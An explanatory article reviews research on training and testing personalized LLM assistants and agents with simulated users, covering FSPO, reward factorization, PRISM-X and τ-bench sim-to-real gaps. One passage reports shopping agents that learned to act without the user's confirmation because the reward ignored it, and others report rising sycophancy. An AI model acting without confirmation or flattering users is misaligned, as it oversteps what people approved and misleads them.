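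On the shopping tasks, an agent trained with complete replies succeeded 53.9% of the time with complete replies and 41.2% with the 40% loss. An agent trained with the 40% loss succeeded 47.1% and 39.2% of the time, so it was no better with the loss it had trained on and worse with complete replies. On the booking tasks, the two agents were almost equal with the 40% loss, at 74.6% and 74.8%.

These users differ much more simply than those in the earlier experiments. Only the amount of information changes, while the goals, personality and definition of success stay the same. The agent therefore has few new habits to learn that would help with one user but hurt with another. The training method also matters. In the method Bao and colleagues devised, the agent keeps notes on what the task still requires, and credit is assigned by comparing attempts that have reached the same point. A smaller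 agent trained this way with the 40% loss succeeded on 76.8% of bookings under that loss and 84.1% with complete replies. The standard method achieved 72.0% under the same loss.

An exploratory experiment in the same paper shows how easily chance can look like a matched advantage. The researchers trained one agent with a 20-billion-parameter simulator and another with a 120-billion-parameter one from the same company. After four passes through the training tasks, the agents seemed fitted to their simulators: each beat the other with its own simulator, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, the pattern had disappeared. Repeated evaluations of a single agent had standard deviations of 2.9 to 9.5 points, and the researchers had trained each agent only once, so they don't interpret either result as a stable difference.

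Most cross-simulator results need the same caution. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, the margins of error on the simulated scores are only a few tenths of a point, but they cover variation among test conversations, not among repeated training runs. Bao and colleagues found a spread of 6.1 points among three training runs with identical settings. Variation of that size could explain a three-point gap between single runs, but not the 54-point gap between the rule-based and neural callers.

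### What a cross-simulator test can reject

A large drop in performance with a new simulator shows that a gain depends on the training simulator. The system may still work well for people, because the new simulator may be harder than they are. The restaurant system's 71.5% success rate with the neural caller would have looked like a failure, but the system worked for nine people in ten.

Cross-simulator tests have predicted the ranking of training methods more reliably than the size of the differences between them. In the three studies that also tested people, scores with unfamiliar simulators ranked the methods in roughly the same order as the human results did, while scores with the training simulator often didn't. Such a test can therefore help a developer choose between two training methods, especially if the test user is less cooperative than the training user and the judges change too.

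Passing the test doesn't prove that a gain will hold for real people. The judges may be the same, as they apparently were for the 12-point gain, or the simulators may share a bias, as the three commercial models did when they made τ-bench too easy. The measure of success may also leave out something that matters to users, as Bao and colleagues found with their shopping agents. When the user's "yes" to a proposed action was among the lost sentences, the untrained agent asked again 74% of the time. After training with complete replies, the agent went ahead without the confirmation 78% of the time. The training reward depended only on whether the final database was correct, so it didn't penalize this habit. Replacing the simulated user would not expose the habit either, as long as the scoring stayed the same.

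Most of these systems are also not personalized. A simulated diner has a written list of requirements that any simulator can follow. Suh and colleagues varied the behavior of one of their simulators, but the assistant received no user profile, and the judges scored general helpfulness. Personalization makes the cross-simulator test harder to interpret, because two simulators can add different details where Dorota's persona is incomplete. A model that does badly with the second simulator may have learned the first one's quirks, or it may have learned a consistent version of Dorota that differs from the second simulator's version.

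Swapping profiles would help separate personalization from general improvement, as with PERSONA's retired manager and ten-year-old. The developer has the trained model answer Dorota's prompts twice, once with her profile and once with a student's, and a second simulator playing Dorota chooses between the answers. A preference for warm openings would mostly cancel out, because the same model writes both answers. If the simulator prefers the answers written with Dorota's profile, the model has learned to use the profile in a way that carries over to another simulator. If it shows no preference, any gains from training were probably not personal.

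## Tests with real people of models trained on simulated preferences

A few research groups have trained personalized models on simulated preferences and then asked real people to judge the results. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) compared a model trained this way with the model it started from. Simulated users preferred the trained model's answers 82.6% of the time, while real people did so 68.2% of the time. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, training with a role-played user produced a large gain in simulation but almost none with real people.

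### How FSPO learns a user's taste from a few choices

FSPO (few-shot preference optimization) puts a user's past choices in the prompt, before the new question, and the model adapts its answer to them. The model therefore doesn't need retraining for each new user.

To train the model, the researchers take one simulated user, put up to eight of that user's labeled pairs in the prompt, and reward the model for favoring the answer the same user chose in another pair. Then they move on to the next user. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a model practices on many small tasks so that it can pick up a new one quickly. Here each user is a task. The loss for each new pair is

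h = log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

π is the probability that the model gives an answer after reading the earlier choices, π₀ is the probability under the reference model from before this stage of training, and β is a constant. The loss is smallest when training has raised the chosen answer over the rejected one by a fixed amount. This objective is called IPO and is a close relative of DPO.

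Eight choices between two answers can distinguish at most 2⁸, or 256, kinds of user. The model can optionally write a description of the user from these choices, then use it to answer.

### Making the simulated users consistent

Singh and colleagues generated over a million synthetic preferences for three kinds of task. Only one of these, a role-play task with everyday questions, was later tested with people. Each of its 1,500 personas starts from an age, a gender and a region. GPT-4o wrote the questions, such as a request for a film for family night. Several models then wrote the answers, each from a different viewpoint, which made the answers much more varied than those sampled repeatedly from one model.

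The first personas were too vague to give stable labels. In the researchers' example, a persona with no stated diet might prefer a vegan cake recipe in one pair and a steakhouse in another. They had GPT-4o go through the pairs and label each one based on the persona. When the persona didn't determine the answer, GPT-4o chose one at random and added a line to the persona so that a later labeler would make the same choice. For example, if Dorota's page didn't indicate whether she would rather learn to cook from a book or a video, GPT-4o might pick the book and add that she prefers traditional ways of learning. The researchers then used the finished persona to relabel all of that user's pairs.

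The researchers measured the effect by having GPT-4o label the same pairs repeatedly and calculating the entropy of the labels. Entropy is zero if the label never changes and 0.69 nats if both labels are equally likely. The entropy fell from 0.64 to 0.13. If all pairs were alike, that would be a change from a 66–34 split between the two answers to a 97–3 split.

They also showed the labeler each pair in both orders and dropped pairs whose label changed with the order, in both training and testing. They regenerated data when users disagreed with one another too much, because some overlap helps the model apply what it learns from one user to another.

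These steps make the training data cleaner, but they also make simulated users easier to predict than people. Nobody can reliably predict a choice that would split 66–34 if the same user made it repeatedly, and refinement removes most of those choices. A real person may well have tastes that seem inconsistent, such as liking both vegan cake and steakhouses. The filter also makes the test more predictable by removing comparisons in which the simulated user has no firm preference, whereas a person in a study has to pick one anyway.

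That alone could account for the whole drop from 82.6% to 68.2%. Suppose participants had a firm preference in 56% of comparisons and picked at random in the other 44%. If FSPO won 82.6% of the comparisons where they had a firm preference, it would win 68% overall, even if the simulator had no systematic error. Simulator error could also produce the drop. Asking participants to repeat some choices would help separate the two explanations, but Singh and colleagues did not report doing so.

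### How much of the gain survived

GPT-4o produced the training preferences and judged the simulated test with the same labeling procedure, but the test used new personas and questions.

| Method, compared with the untrained model | Win rate with simulated users | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model given the user's choices | 63.2% | Not tested |
| Model trained with IPO, without personalization | 72.4% | Not tested |
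| FSPO | 82.6% | 68.2% |
| FSPO, writing a description of the user first | 90.3% | Not reported separately |
| Untrained model given the full persona | 90.9% | Not tested |

The researchers recruited 50 people online for the human test, evenly split across genders and continents. Each person first chose between two answers to each of nine questions, and the model used these choices as its examples. They then compared a personalized answer with a baseline answer for each of 11 new questions. FSPO won 68.2% of the time against the untrained model and 72.3% against a model fine-tuned on the synthetic answers without learning from the comparisons.

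FSPO's win rate against the untrained model was 82.6% with simulated users and 68.2% with people. Its lead over an even split was therefore 32.6 points with simulated users and 18.2 points with people, or about 56% as large. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the lead fell from 1.56 points to 0.76, or 49% as large. The paper's abstract suggests a similar fall, from 87% to 70%, but the 87% is an average over three kinds of task, two of which people never judged.

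Even the 56% figure is rough, because the paper doesn't specify whether participants saw answers from the version that writes a description first. If they did, the simulated figure to compare against is 90.3%, and only 45% of the excess remained with real participants.

The sample is also small. The reported p-value, 5.65 × 10⁻⁹, is about what 250 comparisons would give at this win rate, so the 550 comparisons were probably split between the two baselines. If so, the 95% interval for the human win rate is about 62% to 74%, and the surviving share could be from 38% to 74%. One person's choices tend to be similar, and accounting for that would widen the interval.

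The two tests also differ in other ways. In the human study, Singh and colleagues told the untrained model to write in paragraphs and match FSPO's usual length of about 250 words, and they made sure that both answers offered the same number of viewpoints. These controls, which the paper describes in full only for the human study, may have removed advantages that FSPO kept in the simulated test. The participants were also not the people described in the personas, whereas Kirk and colleagues gave each participant in their experiment a simulated counterpart.

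### Adapted to one person, or better for everyone

The 68.2% doesn't separate adaptation to each person from a general improvement that almost everyone would like.

The simulated results suggest that this general improvement is large. The IPO model trained without personalization won 72.4% of simulated comparisons with the untrained model, a higher rate than FSPO achieved with people. If it did equally well with people, general improvement would account for FSPO's entire human result, but Singh and colleagues did not include it in the human study. The fine-tuned baseline is only a partial substitute, because it learned to imitate the synthetic answers but not to tell preferred ones from rejected ones.

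FSPO seems to adapt to its simulated users. It won 65.7% of comparisons with one example choice, 69.3% with two, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight, whereas a purely general improvement wouldn't depend on the number of choices. By the Bradley-Terry formula, FSPO's 82.6% and the IPO model's 72.4% imply that simulated users would prefer FSPO to the IPO model about 64% of the time. We don't know the corresponding figure for real people.

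The researchers could have tested this in the human study with almost no extra work, by showing each participant the answer meant for someone who made the opposite choices. The study's web app already used answers computed in advance for all 512 possible patterns of nine choices between two answers.

General improvement can produce a win rate of this kind, as a study of assistants that offer help unprompted shows. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, trained a small model on about 100,000 examples from personas played by GPT-4.1. They then showed 34 people illustrated everyday situations, each with a response from the personalized assistant and one from a baseline without personalization. Participants picked the personalized response 62% of the time. But the assistant had no history for them, and the paper links the responses to synthetic personas they knew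 nothing about. Participants were choosing responses tailored to someone else, so the 62% is better evidence of good general behavior, such as not interrupting at a bad moment, than of personalization.

The same participants then took part in a better test of adaptation. A third of them used an assistant that adjusted after each round of feedback, a third used one that never changed, and a third used one that alternated. The adaptive assistant got higher average ratings than the fixed one for trust, comfort and satisfaction, and the alternating one's ratings generally fell in between. All the assistants had the same training, so this design isolates the effect of adaptation. But each group had only about 11 people, too few for a reliable estimate of that effect, and Xuan and colleagues treat the result as descriptive.

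The simulated scores also depended on which model played the user. The assistant's timing agreed with GPT-4.1's judgment 87.5% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4's 54.6%, and Llama 3.1 70B's 40.4%. Yet Llama rated the interactions highest overall, at 0.946 out of 1, compared with 0.923 from GPT-4.1 and 0.619 from Claude. The researchers expected the timing score to be highest with GPT-4.1 because it had helped produce the training data.

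FSPO's appendix also reports a test on PRISM, the collection of ratings by real people. Given some of a person's choices, FSPO picked the answer that person preferred in new pairs 82.8% of the time, compared with 61.7% for a model trained on everybody's preferences together. This is the paper's only comparison of personalized and unpersonalized models on human data. But FSPO appears to have learned from PRISM's own ratings for this test, so the result supports the method without showing that training on simulated users works for real ones. The model also only had to recognize a preferred answer, not write one. The appendix describes the experiment in a single paragraph and doesn't give the number of users or explain how the researchers formed the pairs.

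### The argument from domain randomization

Singh and colleagues' theory of why training on simulated users should work for real ones comes from robotics. A technique called domain randomization trains a robot in many simulated environments with randomly varied properties, such as friction or lighting. No single simulation has to be accurate, because if the variation is wide enough, the real world falls within the range the robot has practiced on.

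In FSPO, every simulated user is such an environment. The researchers add that diversity isn't enough, because a model trained on inconsistent users may learn shortcuts that don't depend on the user. If a persona's choices follow no pattern, its first eight choices don't help predict the ninth, and the model does best by ignoring them. The researchers refine the personas for this reason.

They also argue that refinement makes the personas less limited to the language model's stereotypes. GPT-4o fills gaps in a persona at random, so a user can have any combination of preferences, including ones GPT-4o would not have predicted from the user's age and region. For example, a 56-year-old Swiss financial analyst in the dataset enjoys local cuisine and films with social commentary, and worries about the health effects of cooking methods.

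The argument is sound for everything the researchers varied, including the questions, the viewpoints, the models that wrote the answers, and the personas' tastes. It doesn't cover what stayed the same for all 1,500 users. GPT-4o interpreted every persona, so if it favors warm openings whichever persona it is playing, every environment contains that bias. The same problem would affect a robot trained in a thousand simulated rooms that all had the wrong gravity. Random choices during refinement don't remove the bias, because GPT-4o still determines how the line it has just added applies to the next pair.

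The choices in FSPO's prompt come from the real person, which gives it a protection that most models trained on simulated users lack. If Dorota rejects warm answers in her nine choices and some simulated users did the same, the model may have learned to leave out the warmth. The protection works only for preferences that varied among the simulated users and that show up in the nine choices.

Xuan and colleagues trained their assistant on 10, 100 and 1,000 personas, with the same number of activities for each. Timing and overall ratings improved between 10 and 100 personas and fell slightly between 100 and 1,000. The researchers suggest that the extra personas mostly repeated preferences already in the data. Singh and colleagues instead varied the amount of data per user. Their win rates, again judged by simulated users, rose from 70.1% with a tenth of the preference data to 82.6% with all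 of it.

Singh and colleagues' human result shows that a model trained on diverse, consistent personas can please people, but it doesn't show that the personas' diversity and consistency were the reason. A direct test would be to train one model on the refined personas and another on the unrefined ones, then have people judge both, but Singh and colleagues did not report such a test.

### Building a user from a few basic tastes

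Another method also kept about half of its simulated lead with people. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that everyone's preferences are mixtures of the same few basic tastes. User i's score for an answer is

rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ₁φ₁(x, y) + λᵢ₂φ₂(x, y) + … + λᵢⱼφⱼ(x, y)

The functions φ₁ to φⱼ score an answer on each basic taste, such as brevity or formality, and the weights λ describe the user. The formula has the same form as PersonalLLM's, but here a small neural network learns the functions from many users' choices. For a new user, the method only has to estimate the weights, which takes 10 to 20 choices. It picks the questions whose answers will most reduce uncertainty about the weights, so 15 choices are as useful as more than 40 on random questions.

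The functions used in the human test came entirely from simulated users. GPT-4o played 84 such users, each with two traits from seven pairs of opposites, such as verbose or concise and polite or rude. With new simulated users, the personalized answers won 83% of comparisons after 10 choices and 85% after 20. The researchers then recruited volunteers (28 according to the main text, 25 according to the appendix). Each volunteer made 15 choices to set the weights and then compared 15 personalized answers with GPT-4o's default ones. The personalized answers won 67% of the time (95% interval: 57.4% to 76.6%).

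Roughly half of the excess over 50% remained, close to FSPO's share, but the interval runs from about a fifth to four-fifths. The volunteers were also all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. If they shared a taste for, say, concise and confident answers, the method could have won by learning that one taste.

As in FSPO's human test, no condition separates the effect of adapting to the user from general improvement. Every personalized answer was a revision of the default one, which kept the content similar but also gave the personalized answer an extra round of editing. Revisions based on randomly chosen traits would have shown how much revision alone improved the answers.

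Some volunteers preferred the personalized answers almost every time, while another group was close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that seven pairs of traits were too few to capture what the second group cared about. If so, the simulated users were too limited, since a method can't find a weight for a preference that none of them had. Fifteen choices may also have been too few to estimate the weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* criticizes earlier factorization methods on this point because they estimate each user's weights separately and treat the estimate as exact.

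The paper also reports a win rate of 80.2% on PRISM, but unlike FSPO's PRISM result, this one depends on simulated preferences. The method needs many users to judge the same answers, and PRISM's real participants mostly judged different ones. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o play the participants, using their profiles, and add about 110,000 labels.

### When the simulated user only has to report facts

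Training with a simulated user transferred well in a task that hardly involves taste. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to ask useful questions before producing an image. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and had a language model rewrite the rest as a short request. The simulated user could see the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The assistant's reward was the share of missing details it recovered.

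With simulated users, that share rose from 27.7% to 78.2%. Pranav and colleagues also tested the assistants without letting them ask questions, and the share was 14.8% before training and 13.6% after. The improvement therefore came from asking better questions rather than guessing better. FSPO's human study has no such control.

In a preregistered study, 76 people then tried to reproduce a photograph they could see, working three rounds with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one. With the trained assistant, their results matched the photograph significantly better, after fewer questions and less time. The study measured the match by comparing results with the original photograph, rather than using the judge that had supplied the training reward.

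The simulated user in this study had few ways to get an answer wrong. If the description has a red car, the right answer to a question about the car's color is "red", whoever gives it. But a simulator playing Dorota has to decide what she would like, and it can't check that against a photograph. The simulation did poorly in the one respect where it had to imitate a person's temperament. Pranav and colleagues trained a second assistant with simulated users who lost patience and stopped answering. In tests with impatient simulated users, this assistant recovered 65.9% of the missing details, while the one trained with patient users recovered 69.1%.

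### What a fixed budget buys

Simulated preferences cost so much less than human ones that they could be the better purchase even if they lose half their apparent value when tested with real people. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared the two at equal cost, but for general training without personalization. The researchers put the price of a human-labeled pair at $1.30 and measured the price of a synthetic one at one to two cents, so $100 buys 76 human pairs or, for the helpfulness task, about 9,800 synthetic ones.

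The researchers trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data. The models improved quickly with synthetic data and leveled off after a few hundred dollars' worth, but they barely improved with up to $1,000 of human data. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness, but none did on summarization. Mixing the two kinds generally did worse than using the better one alone.

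Here too, a language model judged the results. Qwen3 32B labeled the synthetic pairs, and gpt-oss-20b judged the trained models. The two come from different companies but may share preferences that people don't have, which would bias the comparison toward the synthetic data. Two of the researchers checked the judge on 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, they agreed with it 72% and 76% of the time and with each other 80% of the time. On summarization, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time. The check is too small to rule out a bias toward models trained on synthetic labels. In AlpacaFarm, where crowdworkers judged the models, human labels produced the better model.

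Models trained on preferences inferred from Reddit votes ended up less helpful than the untrained models, while those trained on comparisons by instructed human annotators kept improving. Votes partly reflect humor and how early a comment appeared, so they are a poor guide to which answer is helpful.

Personalization can combine synthetic and human data. A general model can be trained on 10,000 labels pooled from strangers, but a personalized one needs some from each user. FSPO uses cheap synthetic data to learn how people's choices relate to one another, and then needs only nine choices from each real user. Those nine would cost about $12 at Banerjee and colleagues' price.

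## The same experiment run with real people and with simulated copies of them

In the human tests so far, human and simulated verdicts could differ because the simulator was wrong or because it was simulating different people. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues ruled out the second explanation by running the same experiment twice, once with 530 people and once with GPT-4o playing each of them.

### Models tuned on the participants' own choices

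All 530 participants had taken part in the original PRISM study in 2023, where they described in their own words how an AI model should behave and rated answers from 21 language models. They were born in 52 countries, though nearly half now live in the UK or the US. When they returned in September 2025, their stated preferences had changed little, and 92% agreed that their 2023 description still represented them.

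Each participant compared four models without knowing which was which. The untuned model was Llama 3.1 8B as Meta released it. The pool-tuned model was the same Llama, trained with DPO on the pooled choices of all PRISM participants. The personally tuned model was trained on the same choices with Li, Zhou and colleagues' personalized version of DPO, which adds a short learned code for each participant. The prompted model had no extra training, but its instructions described the participant. Some participants got an 8B version and others a 70B version, and the description contained either demographic facts alone or those facts plus GPT-4o's summary of the participant's preferences.

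In each of the experiment's four rounds, participants wrote an opening message, picked the best of the four models' answers, and kept talking with all four side by side for at least two minutes. They then ranked the models and rated each from 0 to 100. Three rounds repeated the kinds of topics from 2023: anything at all, the participant's values, and a controversial subject. The fourth topic, emotional well-being, was new to the tuned models.

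| Model | Chosen after one answer | Rating compared with the untuned model | Win rate over the untuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personally tuned | 31.8% | +5.8 points | 59% |
| Pool-tuned | 28.5% | +4.3 points | 58% |
| Untuned | 22.0% | | |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 points | 43% |

Tuning on human choices clearly helped, on both the familiar topics and the new one. But tuning on the participant's own choices added very little to tuning on everyone's. The personally tuned model had an estimated win rate of 51% against the model tuned on everyone's choices (95% interval: 49% to 53%).

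Personal tuning leads by 1.5 points in the ratings, which is statistically significant but depends on how the analysis treats technical failures. Participants sometimes saw an error message instead of an answer, most often with the pool-tuned model. The main analysis adjusts for these errors statistically and produces the 1.5-point lead. Without any correction, the lead is 4.0 points. Dropping every round that contained an error leaves a lead of 0.7 points, and dropping every participant who saw one leaves 0.4.

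One result does favor personal tuning. Both tuned models wrote longer answers than the untuned one, and participants liked longer answers. After adjusting for length, the personally tuned model kept a significant advantage over the untuned model on all three main measures, while the pool-tuned model lost more of its advantage. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that the personal codes capture something beyond a preference for longer answers.

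The difference may be small because the original study collected only about five conversations and 46 ratings per person, which is not much to learn someone's tastes from. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that if the same people keep asking about the same things, a pool-tuned model can adapt to them indirectly by learning which answers suit which kinds of question. An average near 50% could also hide gains for some participants and losses for others.

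Without the pool-tuned model, the personally tuned model's 59% win rate would have looked like successful personalization. FSPO's human test had no such comparison.

### GPT-4o in place of each participant

GPT-4o simulated participants under two conditions. In both, it read the person's demographics, description of ideal AI behavior and statement of personal values. In the transcript condition, it also read the real participant's four conversations from a round, then ranked the models. In the full simulation, it got the topic instructions but no transcripts, held its own conversations with all four models, and then ranked them.

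The training preferences came from people, and no model had been trained to score well with GPT-4o, so this test isn't circular. It measures how accurate a simulator is before any model has learned to exploit its errors.

GPT-4o simulated the rankings of the group as a whole very well. Kirk and colleagues estimated each model's overall strength from the rankings, and the simulated estimates correlated with the human ones at 0.99 in the transcript condition and 0.98 in the full simulation. The full simulation put all four models in the same order as people did. The transcript condition swapped the two tuned models, which people had ranked almost equally. However, a high correlation is easier to get with only four models.

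It did much worse for individuals. The comparison covers 1,855 rounds without technical errors. As a benchmark, the researchers converted each participant's 0–100 ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the same person gave in that round.

| Compared with the participant's ranking | Pairs of models in the same order | Same favorite |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own ratings | about 79% | 68.8% |
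| GPT-4o, transcript condition | 61% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, full simulation | about 56% | 32.3% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% |

The middle column comes from Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau was 0.57 for the participants themselves, 0.22 for the transcript condition and 0.11 for the full simulation.

A stronger baseline than random guessing is to ignore the profiles and predict the group's overall order for every participant. Based on the human win rates, this would put about 59% of pairs in the right order. GPT-4o did two points better when it could read the participant's conversations, and about three points worse when it had to hold its own conversations. Predicting the personally tuned model as everyone's favorite would be right about 31% of the time, compared with 32.3% for the full simulation. The baseline has an unfair advantage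 because the group's order comes from the human experiment that a simulation is meant to replace. Even so, GPT-4o did little or no better than a method that ignores who the participant is.

The choice of topic doesn't seem to be the main problem. In another condition, GPT-4o started from the participant's actual opening message, and the results were about the same as in the full simulation.

### Why the group result can be right when the individual results are wrong

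People preferred the personally tuned model to the untuned one 59% of the time. A simulator could reproduce that figure without using the profiles, by picking the tuned model in a random 59% of rounds. It would then agree with the actual participant only 52% of the time (0.59² + 0.41²). So matching the group result is no evidence that a simulator used the profiles.

Some of GPT-4o's errors came from the order in which it saw the models rather than from their answers. In the full simulation, it ranked the first model it saw as the best 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2% of the time. People gave each of the four screen positions between 23% and 29% of their top ranks. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the models in every round, so each model benefited equally from coming first and the bias canceled out in the group result. But in a single round, a participant's simulated favorite still depends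 heavily on the order. If a developer always listed the new model first, the group result would be wrong too.

Other biases don't cancel, but the participants shared them with GPT-4o. Both favored longer and more flattering answers, to about the same degree. The average first answer was 355 characters for both tuned models, 306 for the untuned model and 262 for the prompted one. A judge that always picked the longest answer would probably have ranked the models in the same order as the participants did, with a tie at the top. Some of GPT-4o's success may therefore come from a shared preference for longer answers, and we can't tell from the experiment how well it would rank models whose answers were equally long but clearly different in quality.

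A developer choosing one method for all users, such as tuning or prompting, needs to know which method users prefer on average, so a simulator's errors about individuals matter little if they favor each method equally often. PRISM-X supports using a simulator for this choice when the methods differ clearly and the developer shuffles the answers. It doesn't support using one to choose between personal and pooled tuning, which differed by about one percentage point when real people judged them.

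A claim that a model serves each person depends on whether the individual verdicts are correct. If GPT-4o had to pick one of these four models for Dorota, it would pick her favorite 32% to 40% of the time. Opposite errors about her and another user can cancel out in the average, but both of them still get the wrong model. Mixing up who likes what also removes the information needed to train a personalized model, which learns from the labels attached to each user, though it does no harm to a model tuned on the whole pool.

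In PRISM-X, one simulator tested all four models, and none of them had trained with it. This may explain why the group order was correct there, while the matched tests of Suh and colleagues ranked four training simulators in the wrong order. A simulator that can correctly order models tuned on human choices may lose that ability once a developer starts tuning models on the simulator's choices.

Better simulators may narrow the gap for individuals. GPT-4o is now an old model, and Kirk and colleagues gave it a written profile and told it to play the person, a method they describe as widely used but relatively naive.

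### The models behave differently with simulated users

The full simulation also changed what users said to the models. Simulated users tended to discuss long-running debates such as remote work and universal basic income. Only real people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, UK immigration, or news from after GPT-4o's training. Simulated users also resembled one another much more than people did, especially when talking about emotional well-being, so a simulated score for emotional support would be based on many nearly identical conversations.

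GPT-5.4 graded the messages from 1 to 10 on several traits. For sycophancy (here, excessive praise and agreement), simulated users scored 3.41 and people scored 1.18. For naturalness, simulated users scored 2.27 and people scored 7.28.

The tested models, like their users, behaved differently in simulation. Their answers scored 0.41 points higher for sycophancy and 1.25 points higher for taking clear positions than they did with real people. Tuning on human preferences raised sycophancy by 0.50 points, so replacing people with simulated users shifted it almost as much as the training did. A developer who measured sycophancy only in simulation would get its level wrong for every model.

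The direction of an effect can also change. In human conversations, a more sycophantic message from either the user or the model tended to precede a more sycophantic reply from the other, so flattery built up. In simulated conversations, a more sycophantic user message tended to precede a less sycophantic answer from the model. A developer using simulated users to test whether flattery escalates over a long conversation would conclude that the model corrects itself, even though flattery escalates with real people. The associations were small and a language model did the grading, but the human and simulated patterns clearly differed.

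### When information about the user does not improve the answer

PRISM-X participants liked the prompted model least. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) studied this kind of personalization more closely, with newer and larger models. They split it into three stages: working out facts about a user from past conversations, deciding which facts matter for a new question, and using those facts in the answer. Their data covers 50 real users and 550 conversations, mostly from WildChat.

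The first stage looks easier on synthetic data than it is. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B extract facts from WildChat and from three synthetic datasets, including PersonaLens, and three annotators checked whether the conversations supported them. The annotators found an additional 22% of the facts from real conversations doubtful or wrong. Over half of the doubtful facts were overgeneralizations, such as concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. In other cases, the model mistook details of a task for facts about the user, such as five years of marketing experience taken from a fictional cover letter.

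At the second stage, annotators and models disagreed about how much personalization a question needs. Each annotator considered about 20% of the facts relevant to a given question, while the five models tested picked 40% to 60%. The models also agreed with one another more than the annotators did, with an average kappa of 0.60 against 0.43, but the kappa between models and annotators was 0.30. A developer who checked one model's choices against another's would therefore overestimate how well they match people's choices.

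In the third stage, each of the five models wrote a generic answer and a personalized one that used only facts most of the annotators had judged relevant. The annotators compared the two answers on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference and higher scores favored the personalized answer. They rated the personalized answer no better than the generic one in 54.6% of cases.

That figure includes ties, so it doesn't mean that personalization usually made answers worse. The average human rating was 3.18, slightly in favor of the personalized answers. When the same five models judged the answers, their average ratings ranged from 3.41 to 4.02, which is two to six times as far above the neutral point as the human average.

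Part of the reason may be that some models reward answers for explicitly mentioning facts about the user. Several open-weight judges gave higher scores to answers with phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning", which made almost no difference to the annotators. Models that mentioned such facts more often in their own answers also rewarded them more as judges, with a correlation of 0.90, though across only five models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned facts explicitly in just 5% of its answers and marked other models down for doing so, more than people did. Such habits may be another cause of the favoritism seen in the preference leakage experiments.

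However, like the crowdworkers who checked PERSONA, the annotators were judging for other people. They read a list of facts about a stranger and judged which answer suited that person. The questions came from a separate collection, so the users had never asked them. The 54.6% therefore measures how often outsiders saw no benefit. The annotators' ratings also correlated with one another at only 0.33. *Who Is Personalization Actually For?*, the Language Interaction Lab team's own summary of the work, acknowledges that averaging such ratings removes the differences between people that personalization is supposed to serve.

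PRISM-X doesn't have this problem, because its participants judged models adapted to themselves. The two studies mostly tested different things, so their results on whether personalization works conflict less than they may seem to. The gains in PRISM-X came from training on human choices. When Kirk and colleagues simply described the user in the prompt, as Zhang and colleagues did, people liked the result less than the untuned model, largely because the answers were shorter. Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with stronger models. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the best models' personalized answers scored slightly above neutral, which fits that expectation. Neither study found a large benefit from telling a model about its user.

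Simulated users in PRISM-X ranked the prompted model last, as people did, but the judges used by Zhang and colleagues overrated prompted personalization. Answer length may explain the difference, because the prompted answers in PRISM-X were the shortest and GPT-4o favors long ones. The instructions may also have contributed, since Zhang and colleagues asked for a separate rating for each listed fact, which draws a judge's attention to whether the answer uses that fact. Neither study tested these explanations.

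Human labels helped the models at the first two stages. A small model trained on the annotators' relevance decisions matched those decisions better than any of the untrained models, including the largest. At the third stage, reward models trained on the annotators' ratings reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings, no better than the strongest existing judges.

### Cooperative customers and inflated success rates

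Simulated users can mislead even when a program checks the result. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, the study that put 451 people in the simulator's place, kept the agent fixed and changed only the customer. The agent, built on GPT-5.2, handled 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, each with three different people. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, and most of the general-purpose simulators gave it a higher success rate than people did. A developer who required 75% before release could approve this agent on simulated evidence, even though it fails more than a third of the time with people. (The 63.6% matches the figure that Phan and colleagues give for a GPT-5.5 agent, so the two may not be independent evidence.)

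The conversations suggest why the tasks became easier. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. GPT-4o, playing the customer, answered the agent's questions in full sentences and finished in three turns. A person doing the same task typed fragments, had trouble with the login details, didn't know which order it was, and needed eight turns. Across the study, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

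A simulator can lower the agent's success rate without being realistic. The agent succeeded less often with each of four small models that other researchers had trained to imitate users than it did with people. The study attributes this to the models' difficulty following complicated role-play instructions. Averaging their results with those of the cooperative simulators might give a figure near 63.6%, but only because two unrelated errors offset each other.

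A simulator may match human success rates without closely resembling people in other ways. The researchers grouped the tasks by difficulty and measured how far each simulator's success rates were from the human ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was off by an average of 8 percentage points, the same amount that the groups of human participants differed from one another. But it scored 60 out of 100 on the study's overall index of resemblance to people, while the human groups scored 93. It might not be as accurate with an agent that has different weaknesses.

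In a trial with 50 tasks, the researchers tried to make GPT-5-mini behave more realistically by telling it to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed too much uncertainty, and its average error in success rates grew from 18 to 29 percentage points.

The simulated customers also gave more generous ratings. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the human participants, and its ratings were higher than theirs by 55% of the scale for how human the agent seemed and by 18% for overall performance. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

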